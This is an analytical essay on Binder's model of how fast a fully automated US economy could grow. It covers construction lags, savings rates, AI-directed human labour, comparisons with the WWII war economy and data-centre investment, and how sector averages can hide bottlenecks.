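The United States has never expanded its power supply this quickly. In the 1950s, generation grew by more than 8 percent a year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Last Great Electrical Buildout and Our Future*. At 8 percent, output doubles in nine years. Doubling in 4.3 years requires average growth of about 17 percent a year, and doubling in 2.4 years requires about 33 percent. Utilities in the 1950s had to hire workers and wait for customers, so their record doesn't show how fast automated builders could go, but it gives an idea of how large the change would be.

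### Construction lags

The results above assume that a power station starts generating as soon as someone pays for it. Binder next adds a construction lag, so the planner has to supply the steel, concrete and equipment up front, but the plant produces nothing until the lag is over. He gives every sector the same lag and assumes that no projects are under way at the start, so the first new capacity arrives only after one full lag. At emergency utilisation, the time to double utilities output rises from 2.4 years to 4.1 with a half-year lag and 5.6 with a one-year lag.

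A one-year lag adds more than three years because the economy has to build in rounds, and each round adds another lag as it waits for the one before it. The economy first needs more machine works. Their output then equips metal plants and further machine works, which supply the power stations.

Lags also lower the long-run growth rate. Suppose that all capital takes τ years to become useful. The plants that start up today then come from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gτ). If the maximum rate without lags is 0.79, growth has to satisfy

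g = 0.79 × e^(−gτ)

With a half-year lag, the growth rate g is 0.59 per year. With a one-year lag it is 0.49, so output doubles every 1.4 years, compared with every 0.9 years with no lag. The one-year lag also makes the first doubling take more than twice as long, so lags slow the transition more than the growth that follows.

The first part of the series does this calculation with separate lags for structures and equipment. If equipment arrives immediately but structures have a lag, the long-run rates at emergency utilisation are:

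| Lag for structures | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years |

Binder thinks an automated economy could keep the average lag to between 0.3 and 0.5 years, in which case utilities would take about four years to double for the first time. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder also argues that the effective lag is only about half the construction time, because builders commit resources gradually. In a six-month project, the resources used for the foundations are tied up for six months, while those used for the last machines are tied up for almost no time.

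A large data centre currently takes 18 to 24 months to design and build, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, but new generating capacity typically takes several years, and high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more. Permits, routing, environmental review and lawsuits cause much of the delay on power lines, and robots would not make the lawsuits any faster. Even without such obstacles, large transformers have lead times of two to four years.

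Only some of these delays belong in Binder's model as construction lags. If customers wait three years for a transformer because there are too few transformer factories, the planner can shorten the wait by building more factories, and the model already includes the time that takes. Legal delays do belong, because building more factories doesn't shorten them. If legal delays kept the average lag at two years and the trend in Binder's results continued, the first doubling would take eight or nine years.

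### How much people save

The figures so far also assume that people invest everything beyond today's level of consumption. On the fastest path, investment passes 60 percent of GDP by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doubts that consumption would stay at today's level for so long in any real economy.

Economists usually approach this question with a Ramsey model, which looks for the savings rate that gives people the most benefit over time. If the maximum growth rate is g*, the best growth rate is

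(g* − ρ)/η

Here ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait for it. The elasticity η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. When ρ is small, the best savings rate is roughly 1/η. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. A 2018 survey of more than 200 economists found a mean of 1.35.

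Binder adds such saving as the last step in a series of reductions to the long-run growth rate. At emergency utilisation, they are:

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| + cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| + mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| + lags of 1 month for equipment, 6 months for structures | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
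| + Ramsey saving | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Consumption reduces growth more than all the other items together. In the last row, people save a little over half of output, which fits an elasticity of about 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10 percent a year. That discount rate is high, but it could make sense if people saw a serious risk that a catastrophe would prevent them from enjoying the future output. With the same discount rate, an elasticity of 1 would give growth of 0.49 a year, and an elasticity of 2 would give about 0.25, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

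In his August essay, Binder is more optimistic, writing that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. That matches a maximum rate of about 0.83, before depletion and construction lags. With a maximum rate of 0.59, the same economy would double about every 28 months.

Binder drops the Ramsey model for the transition because it would be hard to solve together with the 71-sector model, and because he sees no good reason to trust any particular theory of saving in an economy that is changing so fast. A military race could push saving very high. If two equally large countries can each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Attractive new consumer goods would lower saving, as would fear that there might be no future to save for.

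He instead caps the share of GDP that the planner may invest, while making sure that consumption of each product never falls below today's level. These are the resulting times for utilities output to double, in years, at emergency utilisation:

| Maximum savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50 percent | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
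| 30 percent | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Raising the savings rate above about 70 percent makes almost no difference. In the early years the economy makes too few machines and too little metal to invest more, however little people consume. Halving the number of restaurant meals frees up kitchens and waiters, which a machine-tool factory can't use. At a savings rate of 20 percent, close to today's share of investment in GDP, utilities output still doubles in just under six years if there are no lags.

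Low saving slows growth more later in the transition. At a savings rate of 50 percent with a half-year lag, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. At 30 percent with a one-year lag, utilities output takes more than ten years to quadruple.

Binder also tries a version in which consumption rises at a steady rate regardless of output. Consumption can't start rising immediately, because several sectors already send everything they can spare to consumers and have nothing left to expand with, so he gives the planner a year to build capacity first. Without lags, utilities output then doubles in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4, even when consumption rises rapidly.

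The August essay sums this up as electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in two more. The four-year figure holds if plants keep today's hours, people reinvest everything and new capital works immediately. It also holds if plants run around the clock, with a savings rate of 50 percent and a half-year lag. The second set of assumptions is more plausible, but it depends on emergency utilisation, as do all of Binder's results that combine saving with lags. With today's hours and realistic lags, the first doubling would take longer than four years.

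### Reusing old capital

The United States owns about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and health care. A rapid transition might put some of that capital to other uses. Binder tests this by letting the planner demolish a sector's capital and recover a fraction of its components. An old car factory, for instance, yields some construction and some machinery for other uses, whether the new owners convert the building or break it up.

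Repurposing existing capital saves a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high recovery rate. Most of this capital serves people's current needs, so the planner can't remove it without lowering their living standards. Much of it is housing, which contains little that a factory needs. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars and furniture doesn't help much either, because these goods make up less than 2 percent of consumption in Binder's figures.

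The test covers only moves between sectors. The model already assumes that any plant can make any of its sector's products, so switching from lawnmowers to lathes is free. Reuse may therefore matter more in practice than these results suggest, but only because the baseline already includes some of it.

### What is possible and what is likely

When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview, he objected that Binder shows what is possible but not how likely it is. That objection applies especially to the transition. The planner knows years in advance how much of everything the economy will need, and builds machine works for customers who do not exist yet. Real investors would have to guess, so some would wait to see whether demand lasted, while others would build too many plants of the same kind. Banks might refuse loans, and towns might refuse permits. Each of these would make the transition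 slower than the planner's route.

The seed model gives a rough estimate of the delay. If initial caution halves the resources that go into automated production, the delay is about a year. Continuing waste from bad investments, disputes and shortages is more serious. If it cuts the growth rate from 0.6 to 0.3, matching today's output takes about 7 years instead of 4.5, and every later doubling takes twice as long.

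Commenting under the name djbinder, Binder acknowledges some of what his model leaves out. He assumes the research needed for AI and robotic workers is finished, and he says the model might miss a semiconductor shortage because semiconductors are part of a larger sector.

The default scenario of GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That year is less than three months away, and none of the economists' forecasts come close to that figure. Wachter and Wachter, of the Wharton School and the investment firm Point72, estimate an average rather than a fastest path. They put expected long-term growth at about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk around it. This average leaves room for a small chance of extremely fast growth, so it doesn't contradict Binder.

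Some of Binder's assumptions do make his transition too slow. His planner starts from today's economy, but the economy would probably have shifted towards automation and capital goods well before machines could do every job. In the two-industry example, an economy that had already doubled its machine output would reach twice the original materials output after 2.3 years instead of 3.7. This shortens the time after full automation but not the whole transition, because part of the change happens earlier, while machines still depend on human workers.

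He also holds technology fixed, although he expects AI inventions to transform production far more than robots alone once AI systems greatly outnumber human researchers. Those inventions seem likely to help the later doublings more than the first. A better design for a turbine or a furnace is no use until someone has built the plant to make it, and the machinery for such plants is scarce in the early years.

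However, the model skips a period of learning by assuming a mature automated economy from the first day, with investors ready to redirect their money and robots already able to build quickly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI soon after training it, while production of even perfect humanoid robots would take years to reach the millions. Binder agrees that early construction lags may be longer than the ones he uses.

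Binder is less worried about how long firms would take to adopt the technology. In the August essay, he argues that a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He thinks regulation would also slow the build-out, but that some country would always be willing to allow it, and would soon be much richer than those that did not. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks rapid growth will never happen, but a weaker one to the question of how long the transition would take, because three or four years of slow adoption and legal delay would roughly double its length.

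## What would the first years look like, before robots are plentiful?

In Binder's transition model, machines can do every job from the first day, but almost no robots exist yet. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* projects that if plants run around the clock, the number of robots will pass 20 million around the fourth year. If each robot does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 20 million robots would do the work of 80 million people. Until then, people would still do most of the physical work, so the early boom would depend largely on how much more those people could produce.

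### AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar call this period "AI-directed human labour". They expect AI to take over planning, engineering and management while robots are still scarce, because automating office work requires little new machinery. People would still do the physical work, under AI's direction. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that AI could watch the job and give immediate advice. AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large numbers of people on a complicated project, changing the plan as work went on.

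They estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | about 2 times |
| Organisations are better run | about 3 times |
| More people do manual work | about 2 times |

The first figure comes from studies of how much output varies between workers in the same firm. In a selection of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average. A worker three standard deviations above, roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times as much, or 1.9 times according to a similar study. AI would bring everyone to about that level. Davidson and Hadshar base the second gain on firms two standard deviations above the average, which produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much from the same resources. The third comes from office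 workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. Multiplied together, the three gains come to 12, which they round down to 10. They give no timetable, saying only that the change could in principle happen "quite quickly", depending on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

These gains overlap. A leading firm is productive partly because it employs better workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. The firm may also own better machines, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this in a footnote, and for this reason use two standard deviations for firms instead of three. Differences between workers also come partly from strength, dexterity and stamina, which advice can't supply either. But AI might find methods that no firm uses today, so firms could become more productive than today's best.

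The number of manual workers could plausibly double, but the new workers would need machines to work with. On the textbook assumption that capital earns a third of income, twice as many workers with the same machines produce only 1.6 times as much. Suppose, using the lower figures in the studies, that workers become 1.6 times as productive, their number doubles, and better management makes firms 1.7 times as productive. The first two changes give 3.2 times as much effective labour, which raises output to 2.2 times its original level if the machines stay the same. Better management brings the total to 3.7 times, which is a large gain but far less than tenfold.

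Electricity sets a tighter limit. US utilities could supply at most 37 percent more without new power stations, according to the figures behind Binder's model. Industry uses about a quarter of US electricity, so even if it got all the extra supply, it would have two and a half times as much as now. To make ten times as many goods, factories would have to cut their electricity use per unit by three-quarters, which is hard to imagine for a smelter or a steelworks with its existing equipment.

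So a tenfold rise within a few years is not credible for physical output as a whole, although it might be possible for some products that depend mostly on skilled assembly. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar more cautiously estimate that AI management would speed up robot factories by a factor of two to four, instead of the six their table implies, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

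### An investment boom

In Binder's account of these years, investors would put large sums into automated factories once one costs little more than an ordinary factory and needs no workers. They would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to restart idle plants and run others for longer, so factories might employ more people while the boom lasted.

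In the first years, building robots would add to the demand for steel, motors and electricians before the robots added anything to the supply. The cheaper goods and factory job losses that most people expect from automation could still come later. The effect on wages is less clear. Davidson and Hadshar think pay for physical work might rise, but they point out that a large inflow of former office workers could prevent this.

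### The American war economy

The closest measured case is the United States between 1940 and 1944, when a large economy had to switch quickly from consumer goods to weapons. The table uses figures from *War Production in 1944* (1945), the annual report of the War Production Board, which directed the effort. Dollar figures are adjusted for price changes.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
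| All munitions ($ billion) | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| Aircraft ($ billion) | 1.8 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Ships ($ billion) | 1.9 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| Synthetic rubber (thousand tons) | 8 | 22 | 232 | 753 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 |
| Steel (million tons) | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Refined copper (thousand tons) | 1,296 | 1,402 | 1,402 | 1,313 |
| Consumer durables ($ billion) | 6.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
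| Total national output ($ billion) | 111 | 121 | 132 | 135 |

Wartime munitions output grew more than sevenfold in three years, a continuous rate of 0.66 per year, slightly above the 0.61 that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy at today's hours. But the economy as a whole grew at only 0.065 per year. Munitions could grow ten times as fast because they started from a small base and because the country made less of other things. Steel, already a very large industry in 1941, grew by only 8 percent in three years. Binder's model has a similar pattern, in which machinery doubles within months while power takes years.

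The United States first needed machine tools, the lathes, mills and grinders that cut metal parts. According to TIME's *MANUFACTURING*, toolmakers' deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, doubling about once a year, while their workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* puts 1941 deliveries at $775 million and forecasts $1.5 billion for 1942. Output peaked in 1942, and American Machinist reports that the industry made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than between 1900 and 1940.

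Weapons reached the front well over a year after the machine tools to make them were ordered, even with the government pressing for speed. According to TIME, most of the weapons in use in 1942 had left the factory six months earlier. Those factories had started up in 1941 with machine tools ordered late in 1940. Binder's half-year construction lag covers only one step in such a sequence, and his model has to repeat it for each round of building.

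Consumers gave up mainly durable goods. *Production Miracles* recounts that from early 1942 the government restricted the production of cars, household appliances, toys and even flashlights. Makers of cars, locomotives and farm machinery switched to tanks, jeeps and aircraft parts. By 1944 the output of consumer durables had fallen by 62 percent, yet total consumption was only 2 percent lower than in 1941. This nearly satisfies the rule in Binder's model that living standards must not fall.

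The war also suggests that the model may understate what an economy can gain from existing plants. Binder finds that postponing purchases of durables hardly speeds up the transition, partly because they make up less than 2 percent of consumption in his figures. In 1941 they made up nearly 9 percent, and the plants that made them could also make weapons. The planner in his model can't convert a car plant to make aircraft parts without first breaking it up and losing some of its value.

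Binder's prediction about factory jobs fits the wartime record well. Unemployment fell from 5.0 million in 1941 to 0.8 million in 1944. Employment in manufacturing, mining and construction rose by a fifth between 1941 and 1943, even though the armed forces took in more than 7 million additional people in those two years.

The evidence on prices is weaker. The Board's figures for consumer spending, in current and in 1939 dollars, imply that between 1941 and 1944 food prices rose by about 45 percent and clothing prices by about 55 percent, compared with 19 percent for services. Goods became more expensive relative to services, as Binder expects. But food and clothing prices probably rose because workers were earning more and had little else to buy, whereas Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machines and metal. Price controls also make it hard to know what buyers would have paid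 in a free market.

### Shortages and priorities

As the United States mobilized for the Second World War, shortages moved from one stage of production to the next. After France fell in June 1940, the country lacked factories and machine tools. Once factories had their tools, they could use more metal than the mills could supply. When metal became available, factories ran short of components such as bearings, valves, small electric motors and crankshafts. The War Production Board wrote that "the history of war production is the history of the breaking of bottlenecks." In the first 20 months after the country entered the war, more items missed their production schedules than met them.

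Synthetic rubber output grew fastest because the country had to create the industry almost from nothing after Japan seized the plantations that supplied natural rubber. Output rose ninetyfold in three years, but most of the increase came in 1943 and 1944. Copper output hardly grew, so the government had to take copper from other users. By 1944 the armed services received 83 percent of the brass mills' copper and brass products.

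At first the government ranked orders by urgency. Mason Britton, a former publisher of American Machinist, worked out the system for machine tools. He found that officials knew the country needed new plants but generally did not realise that the buildings would be worthless without tools. A ranking determines which order a supplier fills first, but it does not keep total orders within the available supply. Firms hoarded materials, and aircraft planners inflated their schedules in 1942 and 1943, partly to make sure they would get enough.

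The Controlled Materials Plan dealt with this by dividing the available steel, copper and aluminium among the Army, the Navy and other claimants. It was in full effect by mid-1943, three years after the fall of France. The Board needed about 22,000 employees in early 1943 to manage the war economy. AI could do much of this kind of work quickly and cheaply, which is a good reason to expect a future boom to lose less time to misdirected materials.

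The changeover also made factories less productive. Alexander Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, so the same labour and capital produced about a tenth less by 1944. In a passage in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), Field attributes the fall in 1942 mainly to the chaotic change of products. Firms replaced their machinery and had to learn to make unfamiliar goods while shortages and hoarding kept interrupting production, though experience helped in 1943.

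This is evidence against a quick tenfold gain from AI-directed labour, which would also require millions of people to start unfamiliar work at once. AI instruction could help them learn faster, which is the most convincing part of Davidson and Hadshar's case, but it would not help workers who lack parts such as bearings.

In some ways the war economy had an easier start than a robot boom would. It began with idle factories and millions of unemployed people. A prosperous economy has no such reserve unless AI has already displaced many office workers. The government was also a guaranteed customer, so firms had less reason to worry about selling their output.

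In other ways the war economy was at a disadvantage. By 1944 the armed forces had 11 million members, and the Board considered labour the only really tight resource. Robots would relieve that shortage once there were enough of them. Weapons also can't produce more weapons, and the country stopped expanding its plants when it had enough. War construction fell from $12.7 billion in 1942 to $3.0 billion in 1944. The war is therefore good evidence of how quickly an economy can change what it makes, but it provides little evidence of how long factories could keep multiplying.

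### Data centres

The construction of AI data centres since 2023 is a smaller shift of the same kind, this time led by private investors. At $250 billion a year, spending on AI computing is a little under 1 percent of US GDP. If buildings, power supply and other costs tripled that, the total would be about 2.5 percent. By comparison, war spending rose from 11 percent of US output in 1941 to 43 percent in 1944.

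Investors have committed this money while AI is still far from being able to do every job, which supports Binder's expectation that they would invest heavily. But spending on this scale does not require households to give up anything comparable to the cars and appliances they went without in 1942. It is therefore better evidence of investors' willingness to pay than of how an economy adjusts when much of its industry has to change products.

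Imports also make the build-out easier for the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so American companies can buy them without first building chip plants at home. Binder's model does not allow this because it holds net exports fixed, so a single country could start its boom faster than in the model by importing machinery. If all industrial countries tried this at once, they would mostly drive up the price of machinery.

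Even if investors had plenty of money, many of the first large plants in a robot boom would probably take at least 18 to 24 months, the time a data centre takes now, because the robots that might speed up construction would still be scarce.

### Reluctant firms

Firms may also hesitate to invest. In *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, Gropman recounts that American companies were reluctant to build weapons plants before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, even when offered generous contracts. They had suffered from the boom and bust of the First World War and feared being left with excess capacity. Toolmakers had the same fear, and around 1940 many told customers to expect to wait a year or more, as TIME reported.

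The government responded by taking on much of the risk. In June 1940 a new law allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, to finance defence plants. Federal money covered 31 percent of spending on new facilities in 1941 and 64 percent in 1942. Munitions output more than tripled during 1941, before the country entered the war. Once public money was available, production grew rapidly despite private reluctance.

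Investors in a robot boom would have another reason to hesitate, because the boom's success would make their factories less valuable. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and earns $40 million in its first year. If earnings stay the same, it pays for itself in two and a half years. If competition from newer automated plants halves its earnings every year, it will never earn more than $80 million in total. Those who build first would benefit from high prices early in the boom, but someone who pays boom prices for a factory that takes two years to finish could easily lose money.

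Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the boom but not stop it. He argues that AI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, because firms can assign it tasks as they would a new employee. He also points out that firms and households have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet.

This argument is convincing for office work and for AI that instructs workers through a phone. It is less convincing for automated factories, which need new equipment, buildings and power lines, much as cars needed roads. Binder himself says the comparison with skilled workers applies particularly to software. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* also allows for an initial period before investors redirect their capital.

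Binder's claim that the boom would eventually happen is better supported. Not every firm has to take part, because those that automate can grow by reinvesting their profits while the others stagnate. But a boom that begins with few participants takes longer. In his one-equation model, cutting the outside investment from 13 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent lengthens the first doubling from about five years to about twelve.

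### Regulation and competition between states

Governments might also hold back the boom to protect jobs, to limit the dangers of powerful AI, or to satisfy voters who don't want factories and power lines near their homes. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out, but he thinks competition would make it very hard to stop. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to break the ban would remain for as long as it lasted. Binder makes a similar argument about competition in his interview with Moorhouse.

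The argument is strong for a factory that could go in any of several states, since a town that refuses it usually loses the jobs and tax revenue without stopping the project. It is weaker for power lines, which have to cross every district on their route. Determined opposition in one district can delay a line for years, along with the plants that depend on it.

Binder says that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", which may be true once robots can make everything they need. Before then, a country starting from nothing has to import chips, machine tools and robot parts, some of which have only a few possible suppliers. An agreement among the main producing countries could therefore hold back others in the early years, provided that the producers themselves were willing to wait.

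Their willingness would depend on what they feared losing. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Early in the transition, the same head start would give a much smaller lead for the economy as a whole. If electricity output takes 4.3 years to double, as in his central case at today's hours, a country that starts two years before its rival would have less than 40 percent more electricity than if it had waited. But machinery output could double within months, and a rival that saw another country's production of drones or missiles multiply would have good reason to respond before the gap in electricity output became large.

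## How can a sector average hide a bottleneck?

Economists use the term aggregation for combining many products into one sector with one set of average figures, which can hide a shortage of a few of those products. In Binder's transition model, machinery output doubles within months, but that figure covers lathes, turbines, tractors and lawnmowers together, and the model doesn't track which of them the factories make. Real shortages are often narrower than a sector. During the war, American factories that had enough metal still ran short of bearings and small motors, which a table of 71 sectors doesn't list separately.

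A sector average can hide a bottleneck by treating all capacity within the sector as interchangeable, by averaging the capital that different products need, or by making cheap but essential inputs look unimportant.

### Interchangeable capacity

Suppose a sector makes 95 household appliances and 5 transformers a year, all worth the same. Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and a growing power grid needs them. Power companies now want 20 a year. Appliance factories can't make transformers, so transformer output has to quadruple, which takes two years if it doubles every year. In the table, the sector only has to grow by 15 percent, from 100 units to 115, or not at all if households put off buying 15 appliances.

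The 71-sector US table has a similar group, called electrical equipment, appliances and components. The detailed table lists transformers separately, but puts the large ones for power stations in the same row as much smaller ones.

How long such a shortage lasts depends on what limits the transformer makers. Their industry is small, so quadrupling it takes little new capital. If the right equipment were available, a planner could build all the new transformer factories at once and wait only one construction period for the extra output. But if the factories need special equipment that is also scarce, such as coil-winding machines, the makers of that equipment have to expand first, so transformer output has to rise in steps.

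The delay a shortage causes also depends on when customers need the product. If power companies need 20 transformers a year from the end of the first year, the shortage delays them by a year. If they don't need that many until the third year, and someone starts expanding the transformer works today, there is no delay. A bottleneck therefore does the most harm when nobody notices it early enough to expand capacity in time.

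Figures for spare capacity are averages too. A factory that runs one shift a day can produce much more by running all night, but one that already runs day and night can't. If both belong to the same sector, a model with one figure per sector gives them the same percentage gain. Running plants around the clock shortens Binder's first doubling of power output from 4.3 years to 2.4, but some of that gain may come from plants that don't make the scarce products.

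### Averaged capital needs

Suppose 90 percent of a sector's output comes from light industries, which need $1 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. The other 10 percent comes from heavy industries, which need $5. The average capital-output ratio is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. If the sector reinvests all its output, uses up no inputs and its capital doesn't wear out, it grows at 1/1.4, or about 0.71, per year.

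That rate is correct only if the new capital consists of light and heavy goods in the same proportion of nine to one. If heavy goods make up a share h of what the growing economy needs, its growth rate is

g = 1/(1 + 4h)

| Heavy goods as a share of what growth needs | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years |
| 10 percent, as today | 0.71 | 1.0 years |
| 50 percent | 0.33 | 2.1 years |

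The average can therefore make growth look slower or faster than it would be. Determining which requires knowing which of the sector's products a robot economy would need more of, and a table of averages doesn't include this.

The effect of such an error depends on the size of the industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder raises the capital needs of different kinds of mining and recalculates the maximum growth rate at emergency utilisation. The rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.75 if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need twenty times as much capital, but it falls to 0.41 if oil and gas extraction needs ten times as much. He ran this test to study resource depletion, but it also suggests that a large error in a small industry's capital needs would have little effect on the estimate of long-run growth.

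### Cheap but essential inputs

Economists often measure an industry's importance by its sales, which works for small changes in productivity but can fail badly for large ones. The measure rests on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978, under which a small productivity gain in an industry raises total output in proportion to the industry's sales. Bombarde and Krause (2023), in *Interdependent Total Factor Productivity in an Input-Output model*, repeat an objection from the economists Baqaee and Farhi that the supermarket chain Walmart sells about as much as all US electricity providers together, so by this measure losing Walmart would hurt the country as much as losing its electricity supply.

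For an economy that is about to multiply its output, what matters is how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, nothing can replace the scarce input. At one, firms replace it easily enough that its share of their costs stays the same however scarce it becomes. Suppose that an input accounts for 0.1 percent of costs and its supply never grows, while the supply of everything else, K, rises from 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

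Y = 1/(0.999/K + 0.001)

The table compares this case with the other two:

| Growth in all other inputs | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0 | Scarce input's share of costs at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 9.9 times | no growth | 1% |
| 100 times | 99.5 times | 91 times | no growth | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 993 times | 500 times | no growth | 50% |

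The input's small share of costs is a good guide to how much it will limit growth over the first few doublings, provided firms can at least partly replace it. But after ten doublings, an input that once took a thousandth of all costs takes half of them. If nothing can replace the input, its share of costs is no guide, and output can't grow until the supply of that input does.

Binder's model allows no substitution between sectors, because recipes are fixed, and perfect substitution within a sector, where a dollar's worth of any product is as good as a dollar's worth of any other. If an essential input has its own row, its supply must expand before anything that uses it can grow. But an input that shares a row with a hundred other products could run out without affecting the model's result.

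A reader asked Binder about this for semiconductors, suggesting that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder answered that chips are too small a fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. This is a good argument about an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which was the subject of his post. It is much weaker for the transition, because an industry with a small share of capital is cheap to expand but not necessarily quick to expand. Binder was also sceptical of a chip bottleneck during the transition, but he had not investigated it in detail. He thought it would be easy to separate chips from their larger sector and added this to his to-do list.

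### When merging products does no harm

Under some conditions, a merged table gives exactly the same growth rate as a detailed one. Let S be a table of ones and zeros that adds products up into groups, so that Sx is the list of group outputs. Write A*, B* and D* for the merged versions of the tables of inputs, capital and replacements. The merging is exact if

SA = A*S, SB = B*S and SD = D*S

In words, all the products in a group must need the same amount from each group, per dollar of output. Appliances and transformers could use different metals, provided that they needed the same value of metals in total, and likewise for machinery, buildings and everything else. If both sides of the growth equation (I − A − D)x = gBx are then multiplied by S, the result is

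(I − A* − D*)Sx = gB*Sx

This is the same equation with groups in place of products, and g has not changed.

Merging is also exact when the mix of products inside each group stays the same, even if their recipes differ, because the averages then use the right weights. This is why 0.71 was correct for nine parts light goods to one part heavy.

An economy in transition is unlikely to meet either condition. Machinery would make up a much larger share of output than it does today, and most of the additional machinery would have to be factory equipment rather than garden equipment.

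If appliances and transformers needed exactly the same inputs and capital, a merged table would give the correct long-run growth rate, because an economy with time to adjust could build either kind of factory equally easily. But the economy would still start with the capacity to make only 5 transformers, so the table could badly underestimate how long the economy takes to reach that rate.

### Binder's coarse and fine tables

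Binder calculates maximum growth rates at three levels of detail:

| Case | Coarser table | 398 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's hours (71 sectors) | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Robots and computing at central costs, today's hours (71 sectors) | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Central costs, emergency utilisation (71 sectors) | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Free labour, today's hours (45 sectors, OECD data) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

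The coarser tables give growth rates 5 to 11 percent lower. Binder attributes the gap in the last row to averaging unlike industries, and expects that finer tables for other rich countries would raise their calculated growth rates by a similar factor. More detail might raise the rate because, when lathes and lawnmowers have separate rows, the calculation can drop lawnmower production while keeping lathes.

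But the comparison does not test the effect of averaging capital needs, because the 398 sectors take their capital-output ratios and rates of wear from about 70 broad industries. If transformer works need three times as much capital as appliance factories, neither table would show it. Going from 71 sectors to 398 adds detail about what industries buy from each other, but almost none about how much capital they need.

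Binder explains how the sectors inherit their ratios but does not draw this conclusion, which follows from the way he builds the tables. The conclusion does not settle whether better capital data would raise or lower his growth rates. Better data might raise them if the products a robot economy needs most need less capital than neighbouring products in the table.

The 45-sector result is even harder to interpret because it uses OECD instead of American figures for capital stocks, a different year, and a different method of working out what the capital consists of. Any of these differences could account for part of the 11 percent.

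Binder compares growth rates at the two levels of detail, but not transition times. He solved the transition model with 71 sectors because the detailed version was impractically slow. Each of the 71 contains five to six detailed sectors on average, and the planner can use a sector's plants for any of them. Giving each product its own plants would remove that freedom, which could only slow the first doubling. The finer recipes might speed it up, as they do for long-run growth. Which effect is larger is unknown, so more detail might not shorten the transition, even though Binder found that it raises the growth rate.

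### Differences between firms

Even 398 sectors are coarse compared with individual firms. Until recently, economists could not tell how much information grouping firms into sectors loses, because nobody had a map of which firms supply which. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) used a nearly complete map for Hungary, with 243,399 firms and 1,104,141 supply links in 2019.

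They first measured how similar firms in the same industry are. For each pair of firms, they compared the shares of spending that go to each of 86 supplying industries and added up the part the firms have in common. If one firm spends half its money on metals and half on electronics, and the other spends everything on electronics, the overlap is 50 percent. The average overlap was 23.5 percent for suppliers and 19.3 percent for customers. The first condition for exact merging requires firms in an industry to spend in identical proportions, which would make the supplier overlap 100 percent.

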